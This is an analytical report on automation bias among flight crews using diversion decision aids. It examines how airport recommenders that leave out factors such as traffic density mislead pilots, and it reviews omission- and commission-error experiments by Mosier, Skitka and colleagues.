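# Automation bias in aviation decision support: how pilots who follow a recommendation leave out what the system does not model

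## How flight crews choose a diversion airport and what decision aids do

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue or recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In aviation, it can affect flight crews who use a decision aid, which is software that alerts them to a condition or recommends an action but leaves the decision to them. Every decision aid uses a limited set of factors, so a crew that starts from its advice may overlook others, such as how many other aircraft are heading for the recommended airport.

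Much of the research on this problem concerns diversions. A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination, and an alternate is an airport to which a flight can divert. Bad weather, a technical failure or a passenger's heart attack can force a diversion. Diversions are rare. No official count exists, but Niermann, Küls and colleagues, in *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, cite a figure from the literature of 0.2 to 0.3 percent of flights in American and European airspace. Most pilots therefore get little practice at diversions outside the simulator.

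### From trigger to decision

Zhang, Storath and colleagues, in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, interviewed eight experienced pilots about difficult diversions. One had been flying to Hamburg, with Hanover as the planned alternate, and had to divert, but landed at an airport along the route instead. The pilot did not know whether Hanover would fill up, but reasoned that if half of the Hamburg traffic also went there, controllers might put arrivals into a holding pattern, a circuit in which aircraft wait their turn to land. Holding would run the fuel down to the minimum, and the flight could then no longer go anywhere else.

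Airlines train crews to reach such decisions in a fixed order. One of the most widely used schemes in Germany and other European countries is FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The crew first establishes what has happened, the state of the aircraft, the remaining fuel and the weather. It then lists the airports within reach and weighs the risks and benefits of each. The worry about holding at Hanover belongs in this step. The hyphen stands for a pause before the crew commits itself. Workload rises briefly during execution, when the crew has to tell the controller, set up a new route and inform the cabin and the company. During the check, the crew keeps testing its choice as conditions change. All eight pilots brought up FOR-DEC without prompting, so they evidently remember the training, though an interview cannot show how closely crews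 follow the steps under pressure.

The captain makes the final decision. Under US airline rules, eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* makes the captain and the dispatcher (the airline employee who plans and follows flights from the ground) jointly responsible for planning before departure. During the flight, the dispatcher monitors its progress, sends safety information, and cancels or redispatches the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. The captain commands the aircraft and, in an emergency that needs immediate action, may depart from the rules as far as safety requires. A dispatcher who learns of such an emergency first must tell the captain and ask for a decision, and may act alone only if communication fails.

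eCFR's *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* specifies what the dispatcher must pass on during the flight: further information on the weather, and on irregularities of facilities and services that may affect safety. Traffic at the alternate does not appear there by name. Air traffic controllers supply weather reports, approve the new route and put arriving aircraft in sequence. How they handle a flight depends on what the crew declares. A "Mayday" call (distress) gets different treatment from a "Pan-Pan" call (urgency) or from a diversion with no emergency at all.

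### Fuel, time and traffic

Fuel limits how far a flight can divert. A US domestic airliner must leave with enough to reach its destination, then the most distant alternate that its dispatch release requires, and then fly for 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption. For jets on most international flights, the final reserve is 30 minutes at holding speed, 1,500 feet above the alternate, plus an allowance of 10 percent of the flight time. Whoever computes the fuel must consider "anticipated traffic delays", but they do so before departure, when it may be impossible to anticipate a rush of diverted flights two hours later.

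Crews also narrow their search when time is short. Pilots told Zhang and colleagues that they compare several airports when they have more time, but mostly check whether the first available one will do when they have little. Niermann and colleagues cite simulator work at their institute, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), in which crews took up to 20 minutes to decide. An airliner cruising at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometres) in that time, so airports that were options at the start may now be out of reach, and better ones may have come within range without the crew noticing.

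Crews compare many factors when choosing a diversion airport. All eight interviewees named weather, and some added distance, runways, fuel, parking spots, the political situation, or whether passengers could travel onward by land. One pilot imagined landing gear that would not come down, and asked whether the airport's fire service could lay a foam carpet and evacuate 180 people. The same pilot doubted that any system could cover every question like this.

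One of these considerations is traffic density, the number of aircraft using or heading for an airport or piece of airspace relative to its capacity. Suppose an airport can land 30 aircraft an hour and expects 25. Five diverted flights fit in without delay. If 20 divert there instead, and all 45 aircraft arrive evenly over the hour, the last one waits about half an hour, which is as long as the final fuel reserve on an international flight lasts. A crew that declares an emergency can go to the front of the queue, so density matters most for flights that divert for an ordinary reason, such as a storm over the destination. Those flights are also the most likely to arrive alongside other diverted flights, because the same storm affects everyone bound for that destination.

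American rules require captains to consider air traffic congestion in at least one case. After an engine failure, the captain must normally land at the suitable airport that can be reached soonest. If an aircraft with three or more engines loses only one, the captain may choose a different airport if going there is as safe, but must first consider congestion and other listed factors.

Finding out how busy a diversion airport will be is harder. A crew can ask the controller what delays to expect, ask the dispatcher or the company's operations centre, or overhear other flights on the same frequency requesting the same airport. It can also infer likely congestion from the reason for its own diversion, as the Hamburg pilot did. Cockpit traffic displays help less because they cover only the area around the aircraft, and an airport an hour away lies outside it. Jeppesen's tablet app, FliteDeck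 Pro, offers internet-based traffic, but Jeppesen describes the feature as an aid to taxiing. Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, recounts earlier interviews in which airline pilots asked for better forecasts of weather and traffic along the route.

### Alerts and recommendations

Several kinds of software already support the crew. The flight management system is the computer that holds the route, predicts times and fuel along it, and can steer the aircraft through the autopilot. The collision-avoidance system TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder signals, warns the crew if one comes too close and, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. An electronic flight bag is a tablet that has replaced the case of paper maps, manuals and checklists (DLR, *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit*,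 2025). Landing-distance calculators work out how much runway the aircraft needs, given its speed, the wind, the state of the surface and any failure on board. The stop margin is the runway left beyond that distance. Diversion recommenders combine such results and propose airports.

The tools for diversions are still scattered. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), the simulator study of diversions that is this report's central case, describes them as cumbersome and poorly integrated.

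A decision aid can alert the crew to a condition, such as a wet runway or a nearby aircraft, or recommend what to do about it. Some products do both. After an alert, the crew still has to find and weigh the options, but when the aid recommends one, much of that work appears to be done already.

Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, built mock-ups of two decision aids to discuss with pilots. One showed a table of airports around the aircraft, with warnings attached to particular entries. The other ranked the airports and marked the best. For Frankfurt, the table included a warning that high traffic could prolong waiting times, with an average wait of 35 minutes. The other mock-up ranked Frankfurt first, using twelve criteria that did not include traffic.

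The data were invented, and Frankfurt may well have been the right answer. The scenario was a heart attack, and once the pilot entered the medical emergency, the table version also gave traffic less weight, with the explanation that the crew could declare an emergency. But a pilot could see that judgement and disagree with it, whereas the ranked screen showed nothing about traffic.

### How a recommender scores airports

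Most recommenders first discard airports where the aircraft cannot land within limits, and then score the rest. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

$$S(a) = w_1 s_1(a) + w_2 s_2(a) + \dots + w_n s_n(a)$$

Here $a$ is an airport, $s_i(a)$ is its score on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. The airport with the highest $S$ ranks first.

Suppose a decision aid scores airports on three criteria, with weights of 0.5 for flight time, 0.3 for weather and 0.2 for the runway. Airport A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on them, and airport B scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, so the aid ranks A first, with a total of 0.87 to B's 0.75. If twenty other aircraft then turn towards A, the totals stay the same. Traffic is an unmodelled factor, which means that it bears on the decision but is not part of the aid's data or calculation, so no amount of it can change the ranking. If traffic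 were added as a fourth criterion with a weight of 0.25, the other weights were scaled down to make room, and A scored 0.1 for traffic and B 0.9, then A would total about 0.68 and B about 0.79, and the aid would rank B first.

A factor that a decision aid does not list can still affect an airport's score through one that it does. For example, crowding would lower an airport's fuel score if the estimate of fuel on arrival allowed for expected holding, but not if it assumed a straight-in landing.

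Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, tested a working program at NASA that recommends diversion airports. It rates each airport on factors such as risk in each phase of flight, fuel, weather, terrain, distance and facilities, then combines the ratings into one score, with weights that depend on the event. In their example of a medical emergency, the program ranked Cheyenne above Denver because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport, although Denver was closer to the aircraft. The operator could see the weights, change them and run the ranking again. This gave the operator more control over the factors in the program, but changing the weights cannot account for a factor the program leaves out. Brandt and colleagues do not list traffic among its factors.

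The six participants, four dispatchers and two pilots, were lukewarm about relying on the recommendation without hesitation, rating this 5.7 on a nine-point scale when the display included the weights and other added features. For a very hard task under time pressure, the rating was 8.0. Six people's opinions are thin evidence, but they suggest that a ranking appeals most when the task is hard and time is short.

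Some programs replace the sum with another formula. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, describes a DLR program that compares each airport with an imaginary best one and an imaginary worst one, and ranks it by how close it is to each. The inputs are stop margin, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast storm clouds, all weighted equally. As with a sum, factors outside those five have no effect on the ranking.

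### Aids in use and on trial in 2025 and 2026

Private pilots can already buy an app that recommends diversion airports. Land Now, on sale since August 2026, returns a ranked list of nearby airports when the pilot presses a button, according to General Aviation News' *New App Simplifies Pilot Diversion Decisions* (2026). The feature described in ForeFlight's *Alternate Airports on Maps* (2026) is closer to a planning tool. The pilot picks the alternates, and the app draws the routes and can activate one in flight.

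Much of the published work on decision aids for airline cockpits is still at the trial stage. Airbus (2023) began testing automated emergency diversion on an A350-1000 in January 2023 as part of the DragonFly demonstrator. More general digital assistants are also being tested. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four flights in a light aircraft in May 2025, with simulated emergencies.

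DLR has developed several systems that recommend diversion airports. *DLR Project NICo*, by González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, describes a trial in which seven two-pilot crews flew an A320 simulator with flaps that jammed shortly after take-off, which increased fuel consumption and landing distance. A tablet app ranked airports on distance, fuel on arrival, stop margin and crosswind. The crews liked the app and reported little workload, but no crew flew the scenario without it, so the trial cannot show whether it improved their choices. Ternus describes another DLR system, which groups its factors under distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations.

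The assistant that Niermann and colleagues built evaluates a much longer list of 16 categories of information, including traffic, and always shows three airports. They avoided a display that could rate several airports as "very useful", because pilots would then have to do a comprehensive analysis of their own, which the system is meant to spare them. Its successor is under development from 2025 to 2027. DLR's *Hawkeye* argues that it is needed because crews under time pressure often choose nearby or familiar airports when better ones exist, and because nobody can compare many airports on many factors in real time. Simulator flights with and without the app are planned first, followed by trials on long-haul flights with European airlines.

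A decision aid's recommendation depends on how it weights factors as well as which ones it includes. In its normal flight mode, the assistant of Niermann and colleagues ranks airport and airspace capacity among its three most important parameters. When the crew selects the medical mode, the assistant gives more weight to flight time, weather and hospital access, and less to everything else, including traffic.

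## Automation bias and factors a system does not model

A crew may come to rely on a ranked list of airports instead of comparing the airports itself. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as treating what the automation reports as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) still uses this definition. The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to take the aid's output as the answer and stop looking for facts that might count against it.

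Two years later, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) applied the term to the errors that result from the shortcut rather than to the shortcut itself. A pilot who accepts a good recommendation without looking at anything else has taken the shortcut but made no error, and so is biased only in the 1996 sense. That sense suits diversions better, because the outcome of an unchecked recommendation often depends on what other aircraft do after the crew has decided.

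### Omission errors, commission errors and complacency

An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the automation did not announce it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and misses a drift in altitude. The altimeter no longer matches the altitude in the flight plan, but the pilot does nothing because no alert sounds.

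A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice without checking it, or despite contrary information. The standard example is a false fire warning. In a simulator experiment that Mosier and colleagues recount in their 2017 review, pilots shut down a working engine after the alerting system reported an engine fire that no other cockpit indicator supported.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, a person follows the system without consulting evidence that was within reach. In the strong kind, the person looks at the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. As an example of the strong kind, they cite an experiment in which 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's figure. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong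 one. In a diversion, a pilot who never thinks about traffic at the recommended airport would show the weak kind. A pilot who expects a long queue there, but goes because the tablet ranks the airport first, would show the strong kind.

Complacency means monitoring an automated task less well than the same task done by hand. In studies that Mosier and colleagues review, pilots were less likely to notice an engine malfunction when automation helped them monitor the engines than when they monitored them alone. Complacency is hard to observe because the systems are so reliable that poor monitoring rarely leads to trouble.

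The terms overlap. The pilot who misses the altitude drift has certainly made an omission error, which is the missed event itself, and has probably been complacent, which describes how the pilot was monitoring. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that what they call weak automation bias is also close to complacency.

### Is it an omission or a commission error?

These categories fit the altitude drift and the false fire warning well, but fit a recommended airport with too much traffic less well. In the 2024 simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, pilots flying from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg learned about an hour before landing that a power cut had closed Hamburg for at least the next few hours. The aid did not take traffic into account, and it recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But the closure affected every flight bound for Hamburg, and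 in the real event behind the scenario Hanover had filled up.

Suppose a pilot accepts Hanover without asking how busy it is. The pilot has left something out and has also acted on bad advice. The argument for an omission error has four premises:

1. An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the automation did not announce it.
2. The rush of aircraft towards Hanover is an event that calls for a response.
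3. The aid did not announce it.
4. The pilot would have responded if the aid had announced it.

The weak point in the definition is the word "because". An engine-alerting system exists to report engine trouble, so a pilot has some reason to take the lack of an alert as a sign that the engines are fine. The lack of a traffic warning from a system with no traffic data is no evidence about traffic, and Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the AI considered only what the table showed. A pilot in the middle of a diversion may well not keep track of what the software covers, and a table full of data may well look complete. But in that case the pilot was misled by the table and its ranking, not by the missing announcement.

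The way researchers score omission errors causes a further difficulty. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka counted an omission error only when a participant did not respond to an event at all, because any response, right or wrong, showed that the person had noticed it. A pilot who asks the controller about Hanover, misjudges the likely delay and lands there anyway has therefore not made an omission error. Zhang and colleagues used a similar rule, since they wanted to know whether pilots considered traffic, not how well they assessed it. Skitka's rule would also count an omission error when a pilot never thinks about traffic and goes to Berlin because it is closer. Zhang and colleagues did not count such pilots as failing, because they had not followed the aid.

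The Hanover choice counts as a commission error only if the advice was wrong, the pilot acted on it, and the pilot either did not check it or ignored contrary information. Each condition is less obvious here than for the false fire warning.

The software made no arithmetic mistakes, and by the criteria in its table, Hanover may have been the best airport. The argument that its advice was wrong holds only if "wrong" means bad for this flight on this day, rather than miscalculated. There is precedent for that reading. Mosier and colleagues' examples of commission errors include pilots who followed a poor suggestion from a flight-planning tool with an inadequate model of the world.

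A pilot who chose Hanover may also not have been acting on the advice. Hamburg flights normally divert to Hanover, and pilots who asked for the airline's preferences were told that it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. Some might have chosen Hanover without the aid. An experiment can measure the recommendation's effect by comparing pilots who have it with pilots who do not, but nobody can determine whether it changed the decision on a single flight.

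A careful pilot may have checked the fuel, runway and weather at Hanover and found no problem. But that check covered only factors the aid had already used, so it could not have revealed the traffic.

Jovchevski and colleagues add that an act counts as automation bias only if there is accessible evidence against the automated advice. With the false fire warning, that evidence is on the other engine instruments. No instrument contradicts a recommendation to land at Hanover, so the pilot has to infer the problem from the closure of Hamburg. Jovchevski and colleagues would accept such an inference, because they consider evidence accessible if a person with the right expertise could recognise it as contradictory by thinking hard enough, unless the design of the system or the workload makes the effort unreasonable. A pilot with an hour left to fly can make that effort or ask a controller. The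 Hanover pilot also closely fits a 2004 definition by Mary Cummings, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, under which someone who "does not search for contradictory information" after accepting a computer's solution shows automation bias.

Commission error is therefore the better label, though it is only approximate. Complacency fits worse than either, because nothing on board was monitoring traffic and the pilot had no automated task to supervise. Zhang and colleagues avoid the question by using the term overreliance, which means following an aid when doing so makes the decision worse. The term is accurate, but it applies equally to an aid with a broken sensor and an aid that leaves out a factor.

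The choice of label determines whether one looks for evidence in older experiments where the automation missed an event or in those where it gave a false instruction. It also affects whether anyone asks for a control group. Skitka points out that commission errors are only possible with an aid, so she could not compare their frequency with and without one. But pilots without an aid can also forget about traffic, so a study that counted every unthinking choice of Hanover as a commission error, and had no control group, would attribute some ordinary lapses to the software.

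The type of error also affects the remedy. A designer who sees an omission error will want to add a traffic alert, which would solve the problem at Hanover but not help with the next missing factor, such as a strike by ground staff. An instructor who sees a commission error will tell crews to verify recommendations, which helps only if the instructor also tells them to consider factors that are not in the table.

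### A test for the failure

Since no established term singles out a crew that misses something because the aid lacks it, a more specific test is useful. The one below is this report's own and does not come from the literature. A crew that leaves a factor out of its decision shows the failure if all four of these statements are true:

1. The factor matters to the decision.
2. The aid does not represent it.
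3. The crew knew it or could readily have found it out.
4. The crew would probably have considered it without the aid.

A factor matters if a competent crew that knew about it would have had reason to choose differently, or at least to reconsider. This depends on what was at stake when the crew decided, not on how the flight turned out. An aid represents a factor if its data or calculation includes the factor, however crudely. "Readily" is meant to be less demanding than the standard of Jovchevski and colleagues, which assumes an expert's best possible effort. It covers what a crew could learn from a radio call or from a simple inference based on what it already knows.

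The hardest thing to establish is what the crew would have done without the aid, because nobody can fly the same diversion again with the tablet switched off. Comparing groups gives a partial answer. Let $p_0$ be the share of crews that leave the factor out when they have no aid, and $p_1$ the share that leave it out when they have one. If the aid never prompts anyone to think of the factor, then the share of omissions with the aid that would not have happened without it is

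$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If 30 percent of crews forget traffic without an aid and 70 percent forget it with one, then about four in seven of the crews that forgot it while using the aid (0.4 out of 0.7) would have remembered it without the aid. The comparison does not show which crews those are, so the test is worded with "probably".

The Hanover case meets the test because traffic mattered, the aid had no data on it, and a pilot could work it out or ask. Zhang and colleagues also have evidence that pilots think of traffic on their own. Before the study, they described the scenario to four professional pilots, who brought up traffic at Hanover without prompting. In the study, five of the eight pilots who flew with neither recommendations nor highlighted warnings named it as a reason to go elsewhere. This is enough to say that pilots would probably consider traffic unaided, but not to support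 a much stronger claim.

### Hard cases

Suppose a faulty fuel sensor reads two tonnes too high and the aid recommends an airport that is too far away. This case fails the test for an unmodelled factor, because the aid represents fuel but has the wrong figure for it. If a second gauge disagreed and the crew ignored it, they made a familiar commission error. The factor has to be what the crew is weighing up, which here is fuel. The health of the sensor doesn't count, even if the aid doesn't represent it, because counting it would make every wrong reading an unmodelled factor and the test would no longer distinguish anything.

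If a pilot mistypes the weight of a 64-tonne aircraft as 54 tonnes, the landing-distance calculator returns a distance that is too short. The calculator includes weight, so the error is a wrong input rather than a missing factor. The crew may still show automation bias if they accept a surprisingly short distance without comparing it with their own rough estimate.

Pilots in the United States can receive weather images that combine readings from many ground radars in the Nexrad network. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, relays a warning from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, that the display shows the age of the combined image, not of the weather in it, which is always older. ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar* describes two fatal accidents in which images marked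 as one minute old were up to five to eight minutes behind the real conditions. A storm moving at 30 knots covers four nautical miles in eight minutes.

Suppose a diversion aid scores airports using such an image. If the factor is the storm's location, the case fails the test because the aid represents that location, though inaccurately. If the factor is the hidden delay, the aid does not represent it, and a pilot who has read the warning knows it exists. But a crew with no image would have no delay to consider, so it makes little sense to ask whether that crew would have thought of it. The case falls outside the test either way, although the second description comes fairly close. A crew that trusts the image too much is still making an error, because it treats an old reading as current.

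The simulator study also included a factor that the aid modeled but weighted badly. At several airports in the Hamburg scenario, including Berlin, the runway was slightly wet and the reported braking action was "medium to good". The aid marked this in red. Pilots without the highlights mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Many of those who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the braking action harmless, and one gave it as the reason for looking at Hanover.

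The scoring formula could magnify a small shortfall like this one. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted sum, but they penalised an airport more for missing a criterion than they rewarded it for exceeding one. In simplified form, with $x$ as the airport's value and $c$ as the required value, the score on each criterion looks like this:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} a(x - c) & \text{if } x \ge c \\ b(x - c) & \text{if } x < c \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } b > a > 0$$

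Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ (invented values) and two criteria have equal weight. An airport that exceeds one criterion by two points and misses the other by one scores 2 − 3 = −1. An airport that exactly meets both scores 0 and ranks higher, although the first airport's surplus is larger than its shortfall. A pilot may reasonably disagree with that ranking, and in this system the pilot could relax the criterion and see what changed. Braking action therefore fails the test, because the aid represents it and the pilot can see and question how it is used.

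In the central case, the red marks counted against Berlin and the missing traffic data made Hanover look better than it was, so a pilot who chose Hanover may have been responding to either or both. The test identifies which factor the aid lacked, but when a missing factor and a badly weighted one favour the same airport, it cannot show how much each contributed to the choice.

Sometimes the crew could not have known about a factor that the aid does not represent. For example, a crew diverts to Hanover, and ten minutes later another aircraft bursts a tyre on landing and blocks the runway. The blocked runway matters a great deal, but the crew had no way to find out about it in advance, so the case does not qualify. Traffic is easier to anticipate. Even if other crews have not yet announced where they are going, and no controller can say how many aircraft will arrive, a pilot who knows that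 Hamburg has closed can tell that a rush is likely. That is enough reason to compare Hanover with Berlin.

Finally, a crew may accept Hanover without considering traffic and, by luck, land without delay because most of the other flights choose Bremen or Berlin. The case still passes the test, because the risk of a long hold mattered when the crew made its choice. The 1996 definition of automation bias covers this crew, since it let the recommendation replace its own search, but the 1998 definition does not, since no error resulted. Crews like this one will not appear in accident statistics. Zhang and colleagues excluded luck from their experiment by telling every pilot who asked about traffic, or who expected it to be light, that Hanover was already running out of capacity.

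### Brittleness and malfunction

A decision aid that omits a relevant factor can work well for years. Few flights divert to Hanover on an ordinary day, so a ranking of airports that ignores traffic is much like one that includes it. The two rankings differ substantially only when a large airport nearby closes. Engineers call an aid brittle when it performs well in the situations its designers foresaw and poorly in others. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*, attribute brittleness to incomplete models of the world and fallible problem-solving methods.

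A system malfunctions, by contrast, when it stops doing what its designers built it to do, as when a sensor sticks or a program crashes. Repairing the fault removes the error, but a brittle system has no fault to repair and will keep giving the same bad answer. It passes its self-tests, and checking it against a second copy of the software would not reveal the problem. A disagreement between two fuel sensors alerts the crew to a fault, but two copies of a recommender without traffic data will both propose Hanover.

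The definition refers to what designers foresaw, but designers may know that traffic matters and still leave it out because they have no reliable data. Zhang and colleagues left it out on purpose, to see what pilots would do. In practice, it makes no difference to the crew whether a factor is missing because of ignorance, cost or an experimenter's plan.

Brittleness is also a property of the system, whereas the four-part test concerns the crew. A brittle aid does no harm if the crew notices what is missing, and designers count on that. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes keeping a person in the loop as the usual "safety valve": the software proposes, and a human expert catches whatever the designers failed to anticipate. This works only if the person's judgement stays independent of the software. In the paper's experiments,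 an early suggestion influenced how dispatchers and pilots assessed the situation, as well as how they compared the alternatives.

Mosier and colleagues report a similar result from a study of an aid that offered airline pilots several plans. Under high workload, pilots tended to choose the plan at the top even though information was missing and a better plan existed. They did not notice that the automation had left out a critical factor.

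A crew that doubts a fire warning can check the engine temperature. Participants in Skitka's experiments who doubted the automated monitor could check gauges that she had told them were always accurate. The pilots flying towards Hamburg had no such gauge for traffic at Hanover, so they had to think of traffic themselves before they could notice that the recommendation left it out.

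## Experiments on events the automation missed or misreported

In the early experiments on automation bias, researchers made the automation miss an event, to see whether participants noticed, or report something false, to see whether they checked. Participants could find out what was really happening from other instruments.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

In their 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of a cockpit's jobs. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, according to a 2000 Aviation Today article. The automation failed to report some events, which gave the pilots opportunities to make omission errors, and it falsely reported an engine fire.

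Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could reveal an engine fire. None of these indicators supported the warning, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

False memories may explain part of this contradiction. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots justified the shutdown by citing several indicators confirming the fire, which they remembered but which had never appeared. The same thing happened in a later study. Mosier calls this phantom memory and thinks experience contributes to it, because pilots who know what a fire should look like may see what they expect.

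But the pilots described these indicators only after the flight, when they knew that they had shut down an engine and had to explain why. They may have misremembered the indicators afterwards rather than misperceived them during the flight. If so, telling pilots to check more could still help. That advice will achieve little if a pilot "sees" a confirming indicator at the time, because the pilot will believe the check is done. In either case, investigators cannot rely only on a crew's account of what it checked.

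The researchers also held pilots accountable for their performance to try to make them more careful, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, however, double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This result comes from an analysis done after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable.

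In the fire test, pilots acted on an automated message that they could have checked. They might have trusted a colleague who called out a fire just as readily, so the test does not show how much of their response was due to automation. Aviation Today also mentions a study by other researchers in which 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with traditional paper checklists.

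### Students with and without an automated monitor

Researchers have to present the same events with and without automation to find out whether it makes people less watchful. Skitka did this in the first of the five experiments she reported to NASA, and published the results with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999.

The participants were 80 students, each working at a screen with four sections. In one, they used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another, an aircraft moved across a map, and they had to press a button whenever it reached a coloured triangle, as if reporting their position by radio. A third section contained gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the right button before the gauge returned to normal.

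The fourth section showed half of the students messages from an automated monitor, which announced events and told them what to do. The other half had to rely on the map and gauges. Skitka told the students with the monitor that it could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the other instruments were always accurate.

Each student faced 100 events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The monitor handled 88 events correctly and failed to announce six. On the other six, it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

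Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions. Nearly half followed five or six, and only one followed none.

One figure in Skitka's report to NASA does not fit these results. In her discussion, she writes that students with the monitor were 65 percent accurate on the six unannounced events. They missed 2.44 of the six on average, or 41 percent, so their accuracy was 59 percent. Aviation Today's account of the published paper also reports that students missed 41 percent with the monitor and 3 percent without it. It gives 65 percent as the share of false instructions that students followed, which matches 3.92 out of six, so that figure was probably put in the wrong sentence of the NASA report.

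Despite these errors, the students with the monitor did better overall. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the students without it. The table below breaks down this difference by kind of event, using the averages in Skitka's report. The figures for the last two kinds were calculated by subtraction.

| What the monitor did | Events | Correct with monitor | Correct without monitor |
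|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The monitor gained its users about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and cost them about six on the other 12. Per event, that is a gain of roughly 0.127 when the monitor was right and a loss of 0.516 when it failed. If $f$ is the share of events on which the monitor fails, the gains and losses cancel out when

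$$0.127(1-f) = 0.516f$$

This gives an $f$ of about 0.20. The monitor in the experiment failed on 12 percent of events, so it helped on balance. A monitor that failed on more than about a fifth of events would have been worse for the students than having no monitor, provided they relied on it just as much. The calculation also treats every event as equally important, but in an aircraft one missed warning can matter more than many prompt responses to routine events.

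In the table, students without the monitor scored 97 percent on the six unannounced events but only 82 percent on the 88 ordinary ones, although nothing distinguished the two sets for them. The scoring may explain the difference, because pressing even a wrong button counted as noticing one of the six events. If so, part of the monitor's benefit on ordinary events came from indicating which button to press rather than from helping students notice the event.

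Students missed events that the monitor failed to announce, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent, so blind faith in the monitor does not explain the errors. The errors were more closely connected with what students thought the monitor was for. Those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

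Students who estimated that the monitor gave inappropriate instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds, as one would expect. Skitka reported the opposite, that students who considered the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors, and found this contradictory. The monitor did not seem to free up any attention, since students who had it found the task as hard as those without it and were no better at following the target.

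The participants were students earning course credit, with about an hour of experience and nothing at stake. Still, the comparison of omission errors is strong evidence, because both groups faced the same events and only one had the monitor. Both kinds of error occurred again in a follow-up with 144 students, some working in pairs.

### Failing to look or failing to believe

A student who follows a false instruction may never have looked at the gauge, which Skitka calls "short-circuited analysis", or may have looked and believed the monitor instead, which she calls discounting. To separate these explanations, she ran three more studies in which students read about a situation and chose what to do. Each description included both the computer's advice and the conflicting gauge readings, so nobody could overlook either.

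In the first experiment, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in whether an airport was nearby or far away. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

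The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither source. They mostly followed whichever was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. Averages in the other two studies, about a car and a nuclear power plant, were also close to zero.

Skitka concluded from this that people in her simulator experiments had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and disbelieving what they showed. She considered this encouraging, because getting people to notice information should be easier than changing how they interpret it.

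The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because it comes from students who were given both readings and told how reliable each one was. At a desk, with no target to follow and no ten-second limit, a student can compare two percentages. The same student might defer to the monitor when busy, even after glancing at the gauge. The pilots' phantom memories also suggest that people may look at an instrument without taking in what it shows.

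Students also differed in ways that the group average doesn't show. In the airliner study, individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. A student with an average of +0.33 followed the computer in 12 of the 18 choices and the gauges in six. So some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, and their scores cancelled out in the group average. Some people may discount instruments that contradict a computer, even if most don't.

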